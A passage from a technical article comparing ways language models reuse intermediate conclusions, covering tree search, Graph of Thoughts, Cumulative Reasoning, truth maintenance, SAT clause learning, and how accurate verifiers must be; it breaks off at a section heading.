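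In one of these problems, a summarization model is faithful if it uses content from its input documents. GPT-4 wrote the converse, that all faithful summarization models use such content. In another, everyone at a dinner party has room for dessert, and anyone with room for dessert has room for broccoli. Mauricia has no room for broccoli, so she can't have room for dessert, but GPT-4 wrote that she was at the party and had room for dessert. If these runs followed the loop above, both false propositions passed the verifier. All five final answers were right because the reporter's reasoning didn't depend on either mistake. The five problems illustrate successful runs, so they can't show how often the verifier fails.

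A Python interpreter checks calculations more reliably than another model call, and is usually faster and cheaper. For competition mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues used a prompt that lays out the solution as one document. The document starts with background facts and hints, then goes through a series of smaller questions, each with a sketch of the answer, code to check it, and the result. Running the code shows the model what it computes, but doesn't check whether the code fits the problem.

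Another of the paper's examples shows this limit. The problem concerns a polynomial with distinct integer roots, leading coefficient 2 and constant term 66. GPT-4 wrote that the product of the roots is −66/2 = −33. Python would confirm the division, but the product is −33 only if the number of roots is odd. If it is even, the product is 33. GPT-4 then listed three possible sets of roots, and in all three the product has the wrong sign for the number of roots. The final answer was still right because it depends only on the absolute value of the sum of the roots. The set that determines the answer has three roots, and changing the sign of each one corrects the product without changing that absolute value.

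A proof checker is stricter. It reads a proof in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. Its weak point is the translation into that language. Zhang and colleagues give an example that would affect the Rock puzzle, in which a translator might write "CanFly" in the premise about birds and "Fly" in the premise about wings. A formal system would treat these as unrelated properties and wrongly reject the step from "Rock can fly" to "Rock has wings". Automation is also limited because no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not"), whether it follows from given premises. A checker avoids this problem because it only checks a proof that something else, such as the model, has found.

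### Merging chosen thoughts

*Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that can combine branches by giving the model several chosen thoughts, rather than everything that has passed a check, and asking it to merge them into one. The program can also ask the model to generate new thoughts from an existing one, as in tree search, or to improve a thought.

The user writes the plan of operations before the run starts. To sort 64 digits, for example, a plan might split them into four lists of 16, have the model sort each list several times, keep the best version of each, and merge the results in pairs. The model writes the sorted lists but doesn't decide which lists to merge. In Cumulative Reasoning, by contrast, the proposer can connect any of the statements it receives, and nobody has to specify the connections in advance.

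The program also selects thoughts differently. For sorting, it counts the neighboring pairs that are in the wrong order and adds the number of missing or extra digits. If the model turns 3, 1, 3, 0 into 0, 3, 1, the score is two, because 3 comes before 1 and a 3 is missing. The program can calculate this without knowing the sorted list. But it keeps the candidate with the fewest errors even if some remain, so the merged thoughts may be incorrect.

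Besta and colleagues compare methods by latency and volume. Latency is the number of steps from the start to the final thought. Volume is the number of earlier thoughts that could have influenced a given thought, directly or through others. For a total of N thoughts and a branching factor of k, they give:

| Method | Latency | Volume of the final thought |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | N | N |
| k separate chains | N/k | N/k |
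| Tree of Thoughts | logₖ N | at most on the order of logₖ N |
| Graph of Thoughts | logₖ N | N |

A tree that splits in two at each level and has eight leaves contains 15 thoughts, and each leaf can draw on only the three above it. Merging the leaves in pairs, and then merging the results until one is left, adds seven thoughts. The last of these can draw on all 21 others and is six steps from the start. In a single chain of 22 thoughts, the last can also draw on all 21 others, but it is 21 steps from the start.

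Volume measures possible influence, not how much useful information is passed on. The final merge in this example takes only two thoughts as input, so a detail from an early thought reaches it only if every merge in between keeps that detail. The comparison also leaves out Cumulative Reasoning. If each call reads the whole store, every accepted proposition can directly influence all later ones, so the volume is as high as in a chain. But the latency is as high too, because the proposals come one after another.

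Graph of Thoughts is best known for its results on sorting. Besta and colleagues tested each method with GPT-3.5 on 100 lists of each length. On lists of 128 numbers, Graph of Thoughts had a median error about 62% lower than Tree of Thoughts and cost over 31% less. Compared with a cheaper version of Tree of Thoughts that had fewer branches and more levels, the improvement was negligible at 32 numbers, about 61% at 64 and about 69% at 128, at a similar cost.

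The growing advantage fits the paper's explanation that the model can sort short lists and merge the results more easily than it can sort a long list whole. But Graph of Thoughts was given a plan for dividing the list and merging the sorted parts, while the tree searches had no operation for merging separately sorted parts. The result is good evidence for merging when a task splits cleanly, but it doesn't test whether a model can work out for itself which thoughts to combine. The percentages refer to the number of errors in a list, not the share of lists sorted correctly.

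Besta and colleagues also found that Graph of Thoughts improved results on finding the elements that two sets share, counting country names in a text, and combining legal documents. In the counting task, splitting the text into smaller pieces increased the overhead from the fixed part of the prompt, since every call repeated the same worked examples. Shortening the examples to match the pieces reduced this overhead.

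### One model writes the whole graph

*On the Diagram of Thought* (Zhang, Yuan and Yao, 2024), a later paper by three of the four Cumulative Reasoning authors, proposes putting the process into one continuous output. The model writes proposals, critiques and a final summary one after another, with a marker before each to show its role. It also numbers each entry and lists the earlier entries that entry depends on. Since an entry can depend only on lower-numbered entries, the graph can't contain a loop.

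A critique permanently marks a proposal as validated or invalidated. If a proposal is invalidated, the model can write a repaired version as a new entry. The summary may cite only validated proposals and, for context, the original problem.

The method needs no outside program to plan the search, but a small program called the validator runs alongside the model. It blocks tokens that would break the format, such as those referring to an entry that doesn't exist. If the model also writes a proposition in a suitable formal notation, the validator can pass it to a solver. The validator doesn't check ordinary sentences, so a proposal in plain English depends on the model's own critique.

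In the paper's worked example, the model must determine whether the point (4, 6) satisfies x > 2, y > 5 and x < 10. It proposes four checks, one for each condition and an extra one, y > 0. The extra one is true, since y is 6, but the critic invalidates it because it isn't one of the problem's conditions. "Invalidated" can therefore mean either false or irrelevant. This critic acts as both verifier and evaluator, whereas the verifier for logic problems in Cumulative Reasoning checks only correctness. A true statement that seems irrelevant now may help later, but it can't be reused if the critic's rejection is final.

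Rejected proposals also stay in the context, along with critiques explaining their errors. This could stop the model from repeating a mistake, which Cumulative Reasoning's prompts do little to prevent. But a rejected claim could influence the summary without being cited, since the validator controls the citations but not what the model attends to.

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical account of what the summary should contain. In its simplest form, each proposition corresponds to the set of situations in which it is true, and the summary corresponds to the situations that all the selected sets have in common:

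Summary = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

In the Rock puzzle, suppose Rock could be a monkey, a bird or something else. "Rock is not a monkey" leaves a bird or something else, and "Rock is a monkey or a bird" leaves a monkey or a bird. Only "bird" fits both propositions. Their order doesn't matter, and adding another can only narrow the result or leave it unchanged. If two propositions conflict, such as x > 5 and x < 3, nothing is left, even though each could be true by itself. The formula describes an ideal summary. The model doesn't calculate the intersection, and how close it comes to the ideal depends on its training and ability.

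A model also has to learn the format. Zhang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning (further training) on examples of complete diagrams, which could come from human solutions, computer-generated proofs or an earlier model's output. The paper's stated contributions are the method, the mathematical account and a way to extract the graph from the text. They don't include a measurement of accuracy, so the paper offers no experimental reason to prefer one continuous output to separate calls.

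### What each method keeps

All of these methods store more text than the model uses at any one step, or at least more than it should rely on. They differ in which earlier results can contribute to the next one:

| Method | What the model can build on | What happens to rejected work |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | The current path | The program drops it or leaves it on another branch |
| Graph of Thoughts | The thoughts that the plan selects for a merge or other operation | The program leaves it out of later operations |
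| Cumulative Reasoning, logic problems | Every verified conclusion, though one call may receive only a selection | The program drops it |
| Cumulative Reasoning, Game of 24 | One state from the store of accepted states | The program drops it |
| Diagram of Thought | Every validated proposal in the output so far | It stays in the context, marked as invalidated |

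## When can a conclusion from one branch be used on another?

Accumulation only works if a conclusion is still true outside the attempt that produced it. Many conclusions are, but others depend on a decision or assumption made earlier in the same attempt. Copying those elsewhere causes errors even if every step was correct.

### Facts and choices

In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 10 − 4 = 6 combines an arithmetic fact, which is true on every branch, with a choice to replace the 10 and the 4 with a 6. The player can't make that choice on a branch that has already used the 10 in 10 − 9 = 1.

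Suppose a program ignored the difference and collected numbers from all branches in one store. One branch makes 10 − 4 = 6. Another makes 13 + 9 = 22 and then 22 − 4 = 18. Both are legal, and 6 + 18 = 24, but the combined expression (10 − 4) + (13 + 9 − 4) uses the 4 twice. A verifier that checks only the arithmetic would accept every line. The 6 from 10 − 4 does go together with the 4 from 13 − 9, because they use different original numbers. (Cumulative Reasoning avoids this problem by storing whole states in this game.)

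Some conclusions about the game are true on every branch. For example, "the numbers 1, 4 and 13 can't make 24" includes all the conditions it depends on, so any branch that reaches those three numbers can use it.

Suppositions in a proof work like choices. Take the claim that the sum of two square numbers never leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and start with a single whole number n:

- Suppose n is even, so n = 2k. Then n² = 4k², which leaves remainder 0.
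- Suppose n is odd, so n = 2k + 1. Then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1, which leaves remainder 1.

If a store kept the two conclusions without their suppositions, it would contain a contradiction. Together, the two cases prove that every square leaves remainder 0 or 1, and this result needs no supposition. The proof can apply it to both squares, so their sum leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2. Without this result, the model would have to work through four combinations of even and odd.

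A program can also include a branch's assumption in the conclusion. "If n is even, n² is divisible by 4" is true on every branch, though it is only useful where n is even. Lemmas in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, include their assumptions this way.

### Recording assumptions

A program can do this bookkeeping, as de Kleer showed in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). A truth maintenance system (TMS) is a component that records a problem solver's inferences and determines which statements to believe. Earlier systems marked each statement as believed or not believed in one current situation, which had to be free of contradictions. De Kleer's system instead records the assumptions under which each statement holds, so it can handle many situations at once.

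It calls a set of assumptions an environment. Each statement has a label, which lists the smallest environments from which it follows. An environment that leads to a contradiction is a nogood. When an inference combines two statements, the new label combines an environment from each and leaves out any combination that contains a nogood. For the squares of two whole numbers n and m, the labels would look like this:

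| Statement | Environment |
|---|---|
| n and m are whole numbers | none needed |
| n² is divisible by 4 | {n is even} |
| m² is divisible by 4 | {m is even} |
| n² + m² is divisible by 4 | {n is even, m is even} |
| n² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 | {n is odd} |

A statement holds on a branch if the branch includes all the assumptions in at least one of the statement's environments. On a branch where n is even and m is odd, the program can use the first two rows. The set {n is even, n is odd} is a nogood, so no inference may combine the second and last rows, and both can stay in the same store.

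De Kleer shows how much calculation this avoids with a small artificial search. Three variables x, y and z can each be 0 or 1. The program calculates a from x, b from y and c from z, using a slow function such as (x + 100,000)!, and looks for every case in which a differs from b and b differs from c. Testing all eight combinations separately takes 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking takes 14, because it keeps the result for x while it tries values of y and z. But it discards b whenever x changes, although b doesn't depend on x. If the program stores each result with the assumption it depends on, it needs only six calculations, one for each value of each variable.

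A failure found on one branch can also be used on another. While x is 0, the program finds that y = 0 and z = 0 make b equal to c. It records {y = 0, z = 0} as a nogood, leaving out x because x did not contribute to the failure. The program can then skip that combination when x is 1.

The same test could decide which conclusions a language model receives on each branch, but only if the labels are correct. In de Kleer's system, the problem solver reports which statements each inference used, and the labels are computed from those reports. A language model, however, might write "suppose n is even" and, thirty lines later, state that n² is divisible by 4 without repeating the condition. A verifier whose input still includes the supposition would accept the step, and the program would then store a conditional result as a fact.

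The bookkeeping can also grow large, since n assumptions can form 2ⁿ environments. De Kleer says his system is designed to find all solutions, and that making it look for fewer takes extra work. Tree search with a language model usually needs only one solution.

### Counting the repeated work

A standard example from programming shows how large the saving can be. Let f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(n) = f(n − 1) + f(n − 2). A program that follows this definition without storing anything makes C(n) calls, where

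C(n) = 1 + C(n − 1) + C(n − 2), with C(0) = C(1) = 1

The solution is C(n) = 2 f(n + 1) − 1. Since f(31) is 1,346,269, computing f(30) takes 2,692,537 calls, including 89 to f(20) and 832,040 to f(1). A DAG of the same calculation has only 31 values, f(0) to f(30). Computing f(31) instead adds one value to the DAG but makes the tree about 1.6 times as large. Stanford's *Memoization* (2019), a handout for a programming course, uses this function to introduce memoization, which means storing each result when it is first computed and looking it up afterwards.

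All 31 values follow from the definition alone, so the program can share them all. A search tree can create a similar excess by treating facts as choices. Suppose a proof needs ten facts that don't depend on each other. A tree that includes every order in which the model could derive them has 10! = 3,628,800 complete paths. Merging states that contain the same facts leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, while accumulation needs ten entries.

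A real search would rarely do all of this work, because any one of those paths is enough. It wastes a lot of computation when it keeps abandoning paths for other reasons and has to derive the same facts again on the next one.

### Tree-like and general proofs

The recursion example compares a wasteful program with a better one, and a cleverer calculation might avoid the waste without storing anything. A theorem in logic gives a stronger result. For some problems, a short proof exists that reuses derived statements, but every proof that never reuses them is enormously long.

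The theorem concerns resolution, a method for proving that a set of conditions can't all be true. Each condition is a clause, a list of variables or their negations joined by "or". Resolution has one main rule:

From "A or x" and "B or not x", derive "A or B".

For example, "x or y" and "not x or y" give "y". If "not y" is also one of the original clauses, combining it with "y" gives the empty clause, which can't be true, so the original clauses contradict each other. A proof of this kind is called a refutation, and its size is the number of clauses it contains. A tree-like refutation must derive a clause again for each use, although it can repeat the original clauses freely.

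Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson (2004), in *Near optimal separation of tree-like and general resolution*, constructed a family of contradictions Tₙ, whose size grows in proportion to n, such that

S(Tₙ) = O(n) and S_T(Tₙ) = exp(Ω(n / log n))

Here S is the size of the smallest refutation and S_T the size of the smallest tree-like one. O(n) means at most some constant times n, and Ω(n / log n) means at least some constant times n / log n. Doubling n therefore roughly doubles the bound on the general proof but roughly squares the bound on the tree-like one. The gap can't get much wider than this, because they also proved that every contradiction satisfies

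S_T = exp(O(S log log S / log S))

The contradictions describe a computation as a DAG in which each result after the starting nodes depends on two earlier ones. Every node has two variables. The clauses state that at least one variable is true at each starting node, that if this holds for both inputs to a node then it holds for that node too, and that both variables are false at the final node. A general proof can work through the graph once, using a limited number of steps per node. Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved that the minimum size of a tree-like proof grows exponentially with the least memory needed to carry out the computation when results can be erased and recomputed. They used graphs that are known to need a lot of memory.

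A search program can test a set of clauses by trying a variable as true and then as false, and so on for the remaining variables. If it keeps nothing from failed attempts, its finished search corresponds to a tree-like refutation, so it takes exponential time on these contradictions, however well it picks its variables. A program that stores short derived clauses runs in polynomial time, bounded by a fixed power of n. But the search without storage needs very little memory, while storing every consequence of a set of clauses can take exponential space.

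The theorem concerns proofs that no solution exists, where a search has to rule out every possibility. If there is a solution, a tree search may go straight to it. The theorem also compares the lengths of the shortest proofs, not how hard they are to find. Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal (2011) note in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* that plain case-splitting does better than general resolution in practice, despite its longer proofs, because it searches for them more efficiently.

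### Learning from a failed branch

Modern satisfiability solvers combine the two approaches. A solver receives a set of clauses and either finds variable values that make them all true or proves that there are none. It searches a tree of choices and uses clause learning, which means that whenever a branch fails, it identifies the reason and stores it as a new clause.

Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Too much information*, go through an example with ten variables. The solver sets x₁ to true, then x₃ to false, then x₇ to true, and fills in whatever these choices force. Four of the clauses lead to the failure:

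| Clause | What it forces |
|---|---|
| not x₇ or x₈ | x₇ is true, so x₈ is true |
| not x₈ or not x₉ | x₈ is true, so x₉ is false |
| x₉ or not x₁₀ | x₉ is false, so x₁₀ is false |
| x₃ or not x₈ or x₁₀ | x₃ is false and x₈ is true, so x₁₀ is true |

The variable x₁₀ can't be both true and false, so the solver traces the conflict back. It finds that "x₃ is false" and "x₈ is true" are enough to cause the conflict, and adds the clause "x₃ or not x₈". It then returns to the point where it set x₃ to false, and the new clause immediately forces x₈ to be false.

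The solver found this clause on a branch where x₁ was true, but x₁ played no part in the conflict. The clause follows from the original conditions alone, so it holds on every branch. It serves the same purpose as de Kleer's nogoods, and Beame and colleagues trace clause learning back to that research. They also proved that clause learning can give exponentially shorter proofs than tree-like resolution, and that a slight variant with unlimited restarts is as powerful as general resolution. Both results concern what is possible, and a solver that makes its choices in a bad order can still be as slow as one that learns nothing.

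A restart treats facts and choices differently. *G-RRM* (2026), a paper on guiding such solvers with neural networks, describes how the solver periodically drops all its current choices and starts over, but keeps the most active learned clauses.

Tree of Thoughts gets much less information from a failure, since a rating of "impossible" for 1, 4 and 13 includes no reason that might rule out other states. The model could write a reason, but a verifier would have to check it before the search used it on other branches.

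### Why solvers delete what they have learned

Solvers regularly delete many of the clauses they learn, even though every one is correct. The obvious reason is speed, since the solver has to work out what the clauses now force after each choice, and more clauses make this slower.

Krüger and colleagues found that extra clauses can also slow a solver down in other ways. They ran a solver called Glucose on 53 hard problems from a 2020 competition and saved every clause it learned. They then ran it 5,000 more times on each problem, each time giving it a random 1% of those clauses from the start and preventing it from deleting them. The average running time changed as follows:

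| Problems | Faster | Slower | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a solution | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| Without a solution | 24 | 9 | 1 |

The solver became slower on 21 of the 53 problems, even though the added clauses were correct and it had previously had to derive them. Some runs took more than ten days, although no original problem had taken more than 95 minutes. The added clauses typically made a problem only 3% larger. In 13 cases the solver ran into fewer conflicts but took longer, which fits the explanation that it had more clauses to process. In six others it also ran into more conflicts, so the clauses seem to have led the search in worse directions. The clauses were a random selection, so the experiment doesn't show what a well-chosen 1% would do.

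*Revisiting Restarts of CDCL* (2024) reports a similar pattern from the opposite experiment, in which solvers periodically deleted all learned clauses. This always hurt performance on problems without a solution, but it helped every tested solver on problems with one. This makes sense because proving that no solution exists requires covering the whole search space, while finding a solution only requires reaching the right part of it.

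Solvers therefore need a way to judge which clauses are useful. Many prefer clauses that involve few separate levels of choices. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers*, instead gave each clause a point whenever the solver used it and took points away over time. The solver deleted the longest of the clauses that had no points left. It kept some of the shorter ones because a clause may go unused only while the search is in another region or while another clause does the same work. With this method, MiniSat, an older solver, solved nearly twice as many of 60 difficult circuit problems.

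The loop in Cumulative Reasoning has no step for removing a conclusion the verifier has accepted. The solver results show that a true conclusion can slow a search, but they don't show that a large store of conclusions would mislead a language model, because a model uses its context very differently from how a solver uses clauses.

### Merging identical states

When two branches reach the same state, a program can also save work by exploring that state once and recording either route to it. Merging the branches is safe if their states are the same in every way that affects the rest of the problem, as when the same numbers remain in the Game of 24. This works for choices as well as facts because both routes lead to the same position.

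Tree search over free text doesn't normally use a conclusion from one branch on another. Wei and colleagues define each node by its complete reasoning trace, so even different wordings of the same step can create separate branches. In an example from *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, on one branch a model asks how many pages Julie read yesterday, and on another it asks what number of pages she finished reading yesterday.

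Several recent systems try to detect such duplicates. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, turned each new step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped steps whose embeddings were close together. They tested this on 1,319 grade-school mathematics questions with a small model, LLaMA-3-8B:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated per question |
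|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 separate chains | 81.9% | 830 |
| Best-first search | 82.4% | 2,470 |
| Best-first search with merging | 83.6% | 880 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% | 10,700 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with merging | 84.5% | 3,030 |

Best-first search always extends the highest-rated state in the tree. Merging reduced its output by almost two-thirds without lowering accuracy. Without merging, the search was half a percentage point more accurate than the separate chains but generated three times as much text. With merging, it was 1.7 points more accurate than the chains and generated about the same amount of text. The reduction depends on the search method. On harder competition questions, merging reduced the output of best-first search by more than half, but it reduced the output of beam search, which extends a fixed number of states at each level, by only 2%.

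These savings come from duplicates among the new steps that follow a single state. *EquivPruner* (2025) also compares only these sibling steps and keeps one from each group of equivalents. Neither method looks for different routes that lead to the same state. In the Game of 24, for example, computing 10 − 4 and then 13 − 9 leaves the same numbers as doing them in the reverse order. *Chopping Trees* (2025) also merges new steps before adding them to the states waiting to be explored.

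An embedding model needs special training to recognize duplicates even in this easier case. Wang and colleagues asked people to judge whether pairs of steps were equivalent and compared their answers with the embedding scores. The correlation for an off-the-shelf model was 0.46 on grade-school questions and 0.41 on competition questions, where 1 is perfect agreement. One reason for the low correlations is that the model was often insensitive to differences in numbers. After extra training, the correlations rose to 0.88 and 0.66.

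Some of the training labels came from a test that matches the condition for safe merging. For two states sᵢ and sⱼ, it measures

δ = average of |p(a | sᵢ) − p(a | sⱼ)|

over sampled continuations a, where p is the probability that the language model gives to the continuation. If swapping one state for the other barely changes what the model would write next, the test treats them as the same. This shows whether the states are interchangeable for that model, which may itself overlook a difference that matters.

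A wrong merge can remove a good branch. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping all the original states in a group and extending the highest-rated one first. *EquivPruner* discards the others, which is simpler but makes a mistake harder to undo.

### When reuse saves little

Reuse saves no work if each subproblem comes up only once. Suppose a program adds 64 different numbers by splitting the list in half, adding each half in the same way, and combining the results. This takes 127 calls, and no two of them receive the same list, so storing their results for reuse wouldn't help. De Kleer similarly argues that if every point in a search space is different from the others, a program can't do better than testing them one by one.

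Published methods for language models barely address shared subproblems, whose results several other subproblems use. Yang and colleagues sort methods into sequential, parallel and tree-structured ones, with no category for shared subproblems. They do mention dynamic programming, which relies on storing the results of such subproblems, as an example of why the structure of subproblems matters.

The saving also shrinks if the program fails to recognize a result it already has. In the calculation of f(30), suppose that the program recognizes each repeated request with a fixed probability and otherwise works out the value again, which leads to two more requests. The average number of calls, including successful lookups, would be:

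| Repeated requests recognized | Calls needed for f(30) |
|---|---|
| All | 59 |
| 90% | 66 |
| 50% | 317 |
| 30% | about 8,800 |
| None | 2,692,537 |

If the match rate is above 50%, each repeated request leads to less than one further request on average, so the extra work stays limited. Below 50%, the extra work grows exponentially with n. Imperfect matching can therefore preserve most of the saving in this example. But the calculation assumes failures are independent, and a program that misses a paraphrase once will probably miss it again.

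Natural language also creates false matches. If one branch uses k for the number of boxes and another uses it for the number of apples in each box, "k is even" states a different fact on each branch. Before a program can move such a conclusion to another branch, it has to attach the definition of k and any assumptions the conclusion depends on.

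## What happens when a false conclusion passes the check?

Verifiers and evaluators can accept a wrong step (a false acceptance) or reject a sound step or a promising state (a false rejection). False rejections do more harm in tree search, while false acceptances do more harm in accumulation, where the program can show an accepted conclusion to the model at every later step.

### One false acceptance

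In the puzzle about Rock, one correct step is "Rock is a monkey or a bird". Suppose the model shortens this to "Rock is a monkey" and the shortened version passes the check.

In a tree search, the false statement stays on one branch. The model may go on to conclude that Rock is a mammal, but backtracking to a state above the mistake removes both statements. The damage depends on how early the mistake comes. In a tree of 15 thoughts that splits in two at each level, a mistake just below the first thought spoils seven thoughts, while a mistake in a leaf spoils only one.

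A wrong step can still harm other branches indirectly, because the search keeps only a limited number of states. In the Game of 24, an evaluator given only the remaining numbers would rate the state after the false step 13 − 4 = 5 highly, and that state could displace a sound one from the five that the search keeps. The final check would catch the bad arithmetic, but by then the program may have dropped the state that led to a solution.

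In accumulation, "Rock is a monkey" goes into the store. Whether the model uses it later is partly luck. Suppose the store holds ten statements, one of them false, and each new conclusion combines two statements picked at random. The next conclusion has a 20% chance of using the false one. If it does, two of eleven statements are unreliable, and the conclusion after that has a 35% chance of using at least one of them.

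Once a false conclusion has been accepted, even a perfect verifier will pass what follows from it. If "Rock is a monkey" is wrongly accepted, for example, "Rock is a mammal" will also pass, because it does follow from that conclusion and the premise that all monkeys are mammals.

Sharing conclusions does make some mistakes easier to find. Once another call produces "Rock is not a monkey", the store contains a contradiction, so at least one of its statements is wrong. In a tree search, the two statements could be on separate branches, each of which might look consistent. But the contradiction doesn't show which statement is false, and Cumulative Reasoning has no step for detecting contradictions.

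### One false rejection

When a tree search prunes a state, it loses the whole path to that state unless another branch shares it, so one bad rating can discard several sound steps. This happened when GPT-4 misclassified an obsolete crossword entry as a misspelling. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counted a failure whenever at least one candidate partial solution could still have reached the right answer but the search kept none of those that could. The paper identifies these failures as the root cause of the problems verifier-guided search had at larger scales.

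In accumulation, a false rejection keeps one statement out of the store. The premises and earlier conclusions stay there, so a later call can propose the same statement again or reason without it. If the verifier wrongly rejects a sound statement 30% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject the statement three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. But a verifier that consistently misjudges that kind of statement would reject it every time, and then no conclusion that depends on it could enter the store.

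A tree search should therefore keep a doubtful state if it has room, since it can abandon that state later. A program that accumulates conclusions can usually get another proposal, so it should reject a doubtful one.

### Withdrawing a false conclusion

A program can undo the acceptance of a false conclusion if it has recorded which statements it used to reach each conclusion. In the six-step solution to the Rock puzzle, "Rock is a monkey or a bird" supports "Rock is a bird", which supports "Rock can fly", which supports "Rock has wings". If the first turned out to be wrong, the program could follow the links, remove all four and keep the other two conclusions.

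*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for conversations. A language model reads each message and records its claims, along with the earlier claims they depend on. When a premise is withdrawn, an ordinary program flags every claim recorded as depending on it, directly or indirectly, and leaves the rest alone. This takes time proportional to the number of claims and links, and needs no further model calls. In one test conversation, a team chooses document-editing software based on three assumptions and settles access control separately. When one of the assumptions changes, the program should flag the software decision but not the access decision.

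They also tested the system on a stream of facts, of which 35–40% were later replaced. On questions that needed only one current fact, the system raised accuracy from 46–95%, depending on the model, to 94–98%. In those runs, the benchmark supplied the updates in structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract the updates from ordinary text, the system still did better than a standard retrieval method.

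The guarantee covers only recorded dependencies, so if the model omits one, a consequence of the false claim survives. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that agents store the source and reason for each claim when they first make it, so that they can later revise only the affected part. Cumulative Reasoning's prompts for logic problems contain no request for this information.

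Without recorded links, a model has to work out afterwards which statements depended on the false one. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system in which one model call proposes pairs of statements that may conflict, and another confirms or rejects each pair. The paper notes that this doesn't guarantee finding every hidden dependency. Models have so far done very badly at managing withdrawals by themselves. In *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark of 350 scenarios with explicit dependencies, three models withdrew at most 6% of what they should have. Only one of 3,150 runs fully matched the reference solution.

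Models can also withdraw too many conclusions. In the Rock puzzle, "Rock is a bird" has a second derivation that doesn't use "Rock is a monkey or a bird", so it should stay when that statement is withdrawn. A program that has recorded only the first derivation would remove it. A program using de Kleer's labels would keep it, because the labels cover every derivation.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether language models keep a conclusion that still has support after one reason for it is withdrawn. In the simplest task, a model picks the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the candidate with the highest score. For example, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so B is the right choice. The researchers then withdraw B's priority. B is still right because B has the highest score, but across ten open-weight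 models the average accuracy in such cases fell from 100% to 46.7%. When the withdrawal did change the right answer, accuracy was 93.1%. The models seem to have dropped the conclusion because one of the reasons for it was withdrawn.

Writing out brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence added only about three points on average across four tasks. Fine-tuning on similar examples helped much more, though mostly within the same kind of task. In all these tests, the withdrawn statement stayed in the conversation. A program with a store can delete the statement and have the model derive the conclusion again, which should be safer than asking the model to ignore it.

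### How accurate the check has to be

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, calculate how often a long series of checked steps stays correct. Their program works through N steps in order. At each step, the model writes candidates one at a time from the last accepted state, and the program keeps the first one that passes a check. If R candidates in a row fail, the whole run stops.

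Two rates describe a step that starts from a correct state:

- ρ is the probability that the check rejects a candidate, whether the candidate is right or wrong.
- α is the share of accepted candidates that are wrong.

The second rate, α, depends on the model that writes the steps as well as on the check. Suppose half of the model's candidates are correct, and the check passes 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of 100 candidates, it passes 45 correct and 15 wrong ones, so ρ is 40% and α is 15/60 = 25%. If 90% of the model's candidates were correct, α would be under 4% with the same check.

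A step fails if all R candidates are rejected or if the accepted one is wrong. The probability of failure is

β = ρᴿ + (1 − ρᴿ) α

In the first example, β is 55% with one attempt and 26% with five. More attempts can't bring it below 25%. Retries make it more likely that something passes, but α, the share of wrong candidates among those that pass, stays the same because each new candidate comes from the same model and goes through the same check. Lowering α requires a better model or a better check.

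For the whole run, Liu and colleagues prove that

P(all N steps are correct) ≥ [(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

The first factor is the chance that some candidate passes at a given step, and the second is the chance that the accepted candidate is right. Here ρ and α are upper limits that must hold at every correct state the run can reach. Steps may depend on each other, as long as the limits hold. To reach a target reliability of 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate that the user will tolerate, the program can find a large enough R only if

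α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

The table shows what this means with unlimited retries:

| Steps | Chance that all are correct if α = 1% | α must be below this for 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.51% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.051% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0051% |

If one in every hundred accepted steps is wrong, a run of 100 steps would contain a mistake almost two-thirds of the time. To keep 95% of such runs free of mistakes, no more than about one accepted step in 2,000 could be wrong.

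The bound also depends on how many attempts each step allows. Liu and colleagues give an example with 100 steps, α = 0.02% and ρ = 50%. With up to 12 attempts per step, the bound exceeds 95.6%. With up to five, it would be about 4%, because the check would probably reject five candidates in a row at some step.

Twelve attempts at each of 100 steps would make 1,200, but the program moves on as soon as a candidate passes. If the check rejects half of the candidates at every state, a run takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. After a false acceptance the rejection rate could be anything, since ρ describes only correct states. Even then, the expected number of attempts W satisfies

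E[W] ≤ N + 3NR / ln(N + 1)

which gives about 880 for the example. A state from which almost every candidate fails uses many attempts, but it also tends to end the run, so a run is unlikely to pass through many such states. Liu and colleagues prove that the worst case really does grow at this rate. If candidates at correct states keep a steady chance of passing and α is small enough for the length of the run, the expected number of attempts grows only in proportion to N.

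Repeating the check on each candidate could lower α. If candidates in the earlier example had to pass eight checks that make mistakes independently, a wrong candidate would pass all eight about 0.007% of the time, and α would fall from 25% to 0.015%. But 57% of correct candidates would fail. Liu and colleagues show that if the program adds checks as the run gets longer and requires them all to agree, this loss makes the total computation grow faster than N log N. A majority vote avoids the problem if each check passes more than half of the correct candidates and fewer than half of the wrong ones. Both calculations assume independent checks, but checks by the same model may make the same mistakes.

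The analysis covers a chain in which the program keeps one state at a time. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the run never recovers from a mistake, so a system that can repair its errors may do better. In a branching graph, which the analysis doesn't cover, a final answer might rest on only 20 of 100 stored conclusions. If α is 1% at each, all 20 would be correct 82% of the time, assuming the other 80 have no effect on the model even though they are in its context.

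### What the experiments on reuse measured

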